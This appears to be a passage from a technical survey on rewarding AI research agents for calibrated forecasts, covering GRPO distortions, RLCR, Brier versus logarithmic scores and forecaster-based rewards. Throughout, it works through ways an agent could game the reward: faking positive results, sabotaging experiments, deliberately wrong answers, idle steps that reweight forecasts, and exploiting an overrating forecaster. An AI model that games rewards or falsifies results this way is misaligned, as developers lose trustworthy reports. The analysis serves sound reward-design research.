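### Choosing a baseline for the reward

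The scheme can therefore reward a real skill, but the size of the relative score depends heavily on the baseline. Using Kanke's figures, the agents would have earned the following averages per experiment:

| Baseline forecaster | Agents' average relative score |
|---|---|
| Event rate from the other papers | 0.048 |
| Each proposing model's own event rate, known afterwards | 0.026 |
| Fresh copy of the same model | 0.006 |
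| Average of six models' forecasts | −0.013 |

The average score against the copy is well below the 0.04 that an agent earns for correctly moving a forecast from 0.5 to 0.7, and it is hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose the copy forecasts 0.50 and the agent correctly forecasts 0.58. The agent's relative score is 0.074 if the event occurs and −0.086 if it does not, an average of 0.006. It would take about 600 such experiments for the average to be two standard errors above zero. Kanke's single agents cost roughly $3 per experiment, so 600 experiments would cost less than $2,000, but few laboratories could run 600 experiments that each take a week.

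An agent can still learn to forecast when its average relative score is low, because subtracting the baseline's score does not change the difference in reward between a good forecast and a bad one. Teaching the agent which experiments to propose is harder. If it seldom has more information than its copy, nearly every honest proposal has an expected relative score close to zero, and the proposals that score higher may be those with a flaw the agent has not disclosed.

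Records of past experiments could give an agent a more legitimate advantage. The gains that Wang and colleagues found suggest that an agent that has run fifty related experiments should forecast the next one better than a copy that has seen none of them. The copy would probably catch up if it received the same records, so the designer has to decide what to reward. Withholding the records from the copy rewards the agent for having gathered useful evidence, and keeps rewarding it for the same evidence in every later forecast. If the copy has the records too, the agent earns a reward only for what it can infer beyond the copy, which was too little to measure in Kanke's study.

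## Training models on forecast scores

The agents in those studies received no reward for accurate forecasts. Several groups have since trained language models on forecast scores, mostly using questions that other people wrote.

### From a score to an update

Most of these groups use some version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO scores several attempts at the same question and calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the average score of those attempts. The update then makes the words in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the words in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

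Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.6, and a model makes four different forecasts that earn the Brier reward.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event occurs | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage | Average after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.115 | 0.185 | 0.005 | −0.37 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | 0.075 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.045 | −0.055 | 0.005 | 0.19 |
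| 0.8 | 0.095 | −0.205 | −0.025 | 0.16 |

If the event occurs, the update favours the forecast of 0.8, and if it does not, the update favours 0.5. The honest forecast of 0.6 scores better only on average over many such events, and then only by 0.01.

The last column gives the results for the original version of GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In this example the scores vary less when the event occurs, so the division enlarges the gain from overconfidence more than it enlarges the penalty. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this effect in large groups. With this spread of forecasts, the model would learn as if the true probability were about 0.73.

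The distortion can be severe even with a proper scoring rule. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* used a logarithmic score, which is proper, to train a model to forecast the effects of disturbing genes. With the division, the model's expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) was 0.29 on disturbed genes that were not in its training data. Without the division, it was 0.04. The model picked the right side of 0.5 about equally often in both cases (67% and 68% of the time), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

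When the result is already known, a developer can also adjust the model directly to lower its Brier penalty. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the randomness of sampled attempts. Reinforcement learning is still useful for the steps that lead up to a forecast, such as deciding what to read or which experiment to propose.

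### A Brier term in a reward for correct answers

The best-known method of this kind is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Developers usually train models to reason by paying 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes a confident guess free. Under RLCR, the model gives an answer and then states its confidence *c* that the answer is correct. Its reward is

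1 − (*c* − 1)² if the answer is correct, and −*c*² if it is wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
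|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The score in the middle row is what a model would get if it claimed certainty every time, since it was wrong on 37% of the questions. Much of RLCR's improvement came from lowering that confidence. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and reported 62.1% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.24. RLCR's 0.21 is a little better, so its confidence also gave some indication of which answers were right.

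The reward mattered much more than the instructions. Asking the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR's improvement carried over to new subjects, though much of the error remained. On six other sets of questions, the RLCR model's calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness and 0.40 for the model with neither kind of training.

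RLCR has not preserved accuracy as well in every study. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained models on mathematics problems and compared RLCR with training on correctness alone. One model's accuracy was 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% with correctness alone, and another's was 52.1% and 59.5%. Lee and Lee were testing a rival method, but the second model's 7.4-point gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

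### Why better answers earn more

A reward for confidence could teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose and report zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that RLCR does not reward this. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being correct. Because the Brier score is proper, the model does best to state a confidence of *p*. Its expected reward is then *p* for correctness minus the expected Brier penalty, *p*(1 − *p*):

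*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its chance honestly. The logarithmic score does not work in the same role:

| Chance that the answer is correct | Brier term alone | Correctness plus Brier term | Correctness plus logarithmic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
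| 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic term, an answer that is sure to be wrong earns 0, and an answer with an even chance of being right earns −0.19 on average. To maximize its reward, the model should answer wrongly on purpose unless it can find an answer with at least about a 65% chance of being right.

The difference comes from the stake in the result, which is the slope of *G*. The expected total reward changes with *p* at a rate equal to the correctness reward plus the stake. The Brier stake is never below −1, so a correctness reward of 1 is enough to offset it. The logarithmic stake has no lower limit, so any fixed correctness reward is too small to offset it when *p* is low enough.

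Even with the Brier term, the incentive to improve a poor answer is weak. Raising its chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 50,000 questions drawn from the news, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Under a reward equivalent to RLCR's, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Giving a second point for a correct answer cut this to about 4% and improved accuracy, without worsening the Brier score on the validation questions. With the second point, raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.0575 to the expected reward.

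### When "correct" means "confirmed"

RLCR's success term rewards correct answers, which is harmless in a quiz because a wrong answer is worse than a right one. If a designer applies RLCR to experiments and counts the agent as correct when its registered event occurs, the success term becomes a bonus for positive results, even though a refuted hypothesis is not a mistake.

An honest agent then expects a reward of 0.64 from a hypothesis it believes at 0.8 and 0.04 from one it believes at 0.2, so it will avoid hypotheses that are likely to fail. The motive to falsify results also returns, and for a confident agent it is stronger than under the bonus alone. After forecasting 0.8, the agent receives 0.96 if the event occurs and −0.64 if it does not. Faking a positive result in place of a negative one therefore gains it 1.60, compared with 0.60 under the Brier score alone and 1 under a plain bonus.

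Dropping the success term makes the agent indifferent between positive and negative hypotheses again, but it also gives the agent the same reward for an experiment that is bound to fail as for one that is bound to succeed. No adjustment of the formula can both preserve this indifference and discourage deliberate failure, because discouraging failure requires a higher expected reward when the probability of success is 0.8 than when it is 0.2, while indifference requires the two rewards to be equal.

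The solution is to reward something other than a positive result, such as sound execution. A judge reads the registration, the code and the logs with the results removed, and awards a bonus if the experiment was a fair test of the hypothesis. The agent's reward is this bonus minus its Brier penalty. An agent that runs a broken experiment and forecasts 0 still gets no penalty, but it will often lose the bonus.

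The bonus can be fairly small. Breaking an experiment improves an honest agent's Brier reward by at most 0.25. Suppose the judge is about as accurate as the auditor that Luo and colleagues tested, which rejected 74% of broken experiments and 26% of sound ones. Sabotage then lowers the chance of a bonus from 74% to 26%, so any bonus above 0.25 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.52, gives honest work a higher expected reward.

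That calculation assumes the judge's accuracy stays the same during training. It probably won't, because training will strengthen whatever kinds of sabotage the judge misses, so a designer would have to keep testing the judge on newly planted faults. The judge must not see the results, because a judge who found positive results more convincing would again reward the agent for getting them. But that judge then cannot tell whether the agent invented the results, so the laboratory still needs a clean rerun. A dull experiment can also earn the full bonus if the agent carries it out properly.

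Another option is to let the agent predict whichever result it thinks more likely, and to count the prediction as correct if that result occurs. Hypotheses to which the agent assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 then both have an expected reward of 0.64, so it still has no reason to prefer one over the other. However, the agent can still predict that an experiment will fail and then make it fail.

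A third option is to score the conclusion after the experiment. The agent states its finding, positive or null, and its confidence that an independent replication will agree. A conclusion with a 90% chance of holding up scores 0.81 on average and one with a 60% chance scores 0.36, so careful work raises the average score for either kind of finding. This seems to me the closest match to what RLCR rewards in a quiz, but it needs a replication for every reward and favours safe conclusions.

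### Training on questions about the world

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the Brier score as the whole reward, apart from penalties for malformed answers. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, then added 100,000 program-generated questions. They trained it on each question only once, in date order, because a second pass would have let it memorise the outcomes.

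On about 3,300 later questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.214, the average of seven trained forecasts scored 0.193, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.162. Training therefore closed only about 40% of the gap in Brier score between the model and the market. Calibration error fell from 0.118 to 0.042, which matched the market. The 100,000 extra questions improved a single model's Brier score only slightly, from 0.197 to 0.195.

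A later project, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), improved a larger model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) then trained one model separately on five proper scores, using 7,076 questions about the news. Training with either the Brier or the logarithmic reward lowered the Brier score on new questions from 0.186 to 0.165. The logarithmic reward gave slightly better calibration, with an error of 0.043 against 0.057 for the Brier reward. A rule that concentrated its penalties near 0.5 did worst, with a Brier score of 0.173 and a calibration error of 0.095. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small differences between the Brier and logarithmic rewards may be luck.

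### When one outcome is too noisy

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, had much less success with single outcomes. At many points during each American football game, their model estimated the probability that the team with the ball would win. Scoring each estimate against the final result pulled the estimates towards whichever team happened to win. The model's written reasoning also became incoherent as training adjusted it to produce better-scoring probabilities. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns of a similar problem, in which a model learns to write arguments that rationalise the outcome.

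Singh and colleagues replaced the final result with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. They also kept the update from changing the reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by applying the update only to the final probability. A 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market. But a simple table of past results achieved the same Brier score, so the model had learned little that was not in the table.

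This remedy works for football because thousands of games reach similar situations. New experiments have few close precedents, so rewarding an agent for matching the success rate of loosely similar ones would teach it to predict the base rate. Repeating an experiment with different random seeds gives a better target only when chance causes most of the variation in results.

The gene experiments and the Polymarket questions show that single outcomes are not always too noisy. Football may differ because every play in a game shares the same final result, so a thousand estimates from ten games contain only ten independent outcomes.

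Applying the forecast score's update only to the words that state the probability may be useful for research agents even where noise is manageable, because the score then cannot directly reinforce sabotage.

### The cost in experiments

The earlier example with a true probability of 0.6 also shows how many results a developer needs. If the event occurs, a forecast of 0.7 has a penalty 0.07 lower than a forecast of 0.6. If it does not occur, the penalty is 0.13 higher. The average difference in favour of 0.6 is

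0.4 × 0.13 − 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.01,

and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.2 × √0.24, or about 0.098. The average over *n* independent results has a standard error of 0.098/√*n*. For 0.01 to be two standard errors above zero, *n* must be about (2 × 0.098/0.01)² ≈ 384, or roughly 400 experiments.

A calibration error of 0.2 takes about 100 results to detect, and an error of 0.05 takes about 1,500. The results can come from different experiments if the agent makes the same error in all of them. If the agent is overconfident only about new optimisers, for example, detecting the error takes hundreds of results on new optimisers.

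Kanke's experiments cost about $3 each, so 400 results would cost about $1,200. Training even a small language model from scratch is far more expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put one run of a 486-million-parameter model at about 45 GPU-hours. Four hundred such runs would take 18,000 GPU-hours, or about $250,000 at the prices they assume. A developer can score any number of forecasts against each finished run, but extra forecasts add no new outcomes.

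### Forecasts revised during a run

An agent learns a good deal between registering an experiment and finishing it, and a designer may want to reward it for updating its forecast. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose the Trajectory Proper Score for this purpose. At each step *t*, the agent states the probability *F*ₜ that the task will eventually succeed. When the outcome *x* is known, a proper score *S* grades every forecast, and the total is

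*w*₁*S*(*F*₁, *x*) + *w*₂*S*(*F*₂, *x*) + … + *w*_T*S*(*F*_T, *x*).

If *S* is strictly proper and the weights are positive and fixed in advance, the agent maximises its expected total only by reporting its honest probability at every step. This is because the honest report maximises each step's expected score, given what the agent knows at that step, and adding the scores with positive weights doesn't change which report is best.

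The default weights fall steadily, so early forecasts count most. With three steps, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Suppose an agent gives an event a probability of 0.6 at registration, 0.75 after a pilot and 0.4 halfway through the run, and the event does not occur. Its weighted Brier penalty is 0.36/2 + 0.5625/3 + 0.16/6 ≈ 0.39.

Raghu and colleagues set the weights by the length of each run, which a research agent could exploit if it controlled that length. In a run of nine steps, the first forecast has a weight of 0.2. An agent that already knew its experiment had failed could add six idle steps, forecast 0 at each of them, and so reduce the weight of its early mistakes. A designer should therefore fix the forecast times at registration.

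Runs that stop early are also hard to score because their outcome is unknown. The exact version of the score weights success and failure by how likely each was when the run stopped. The simpler version counts every stopped run as a failure, so an agent could score well by forecasting 0 and letting its budget run out. Both versions assume that the reason for stopping was unrelated to the task's chance of success. A fixed budget can satisfy that assumption, but an agent that abandons unpromising experiments violates it.

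Raghu and colleagues used their score only for evaluation. Ye and colleagues trained a model in a similar way, on forecasts of 1,028 events made at several dates before each event was decided. The model searched for news available on each date and received a Brier reward for every forecast. Its Brier score on new events fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale that runs to 2 because it adds up the errors over all possible outcomes. Training on several dates worked better than training on one. The model got better at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities, both of which a research agent needs to do. But unlike a research agent, which can influence its own experiments, the model could not influence the events it forecast.

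### Rewarding predicted results

Another line of work uses forecasts in training to avoid running experiments. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write programs for machine learning competitions. Normally the reward is the score each program gets when it is run. In their method, world model reinforcement learning (WMRL), a language model reads the program and predicts its score, and the prediction is the reward.

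The computer still runs the programs in about a tenth of the groups. A curve fitted to these real scores corrects systematic errors in the predictions, and the real scores count for more in training when the predictions are noisy. The smaller of two agents needed 286 GPU-hours instead of 883. On competitions it had not trained on, it reached an average leaderboard percentile of 16.4, compared with 15.2 after training entirely on real runs and 12.9 after training on predictions alone.

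WMRL resembles training on a forecast score, but it rewards the agent for proposing work that the language model predicts will succeed, and it doesn't train the language model that makes the predictions. Suppose that model predicts a score of 0.9 for a program that would really score 0.5. Under WMRL the agent earns about 0.9, before any correction. A forecast score would penalize whoever predicted 0.9 for the error.

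The agent can therefore raise its reward by finding proposals that the forecaster overrates. Lin and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to propose improvements to language models, using predicted gains as the reward. The forecaster used records of past experiments, which Wang and colleagues had found improved such predictions. When those records stayed fixed, the forecaster's ranking of the model's proposals eventually became worse than random. Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by regularly running some of the proposals the forecaster rated highest and adding the results to its records. On new tasks with standard language models, the trained model's proposals then produced more than twice the average gain of proposals from GPT-6 Sol.

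Scoring proposals with a forecaster instead of running them saves a lot of compute. Lin and colleagues estimate that running all 25,600 proposals in a typical training run would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours. Developers cannot save compute this way when they reward forecasts, because an agent scored against predicted results learns to match the forecaster's predictions, including its mistakes, which only real experiments can reveal.
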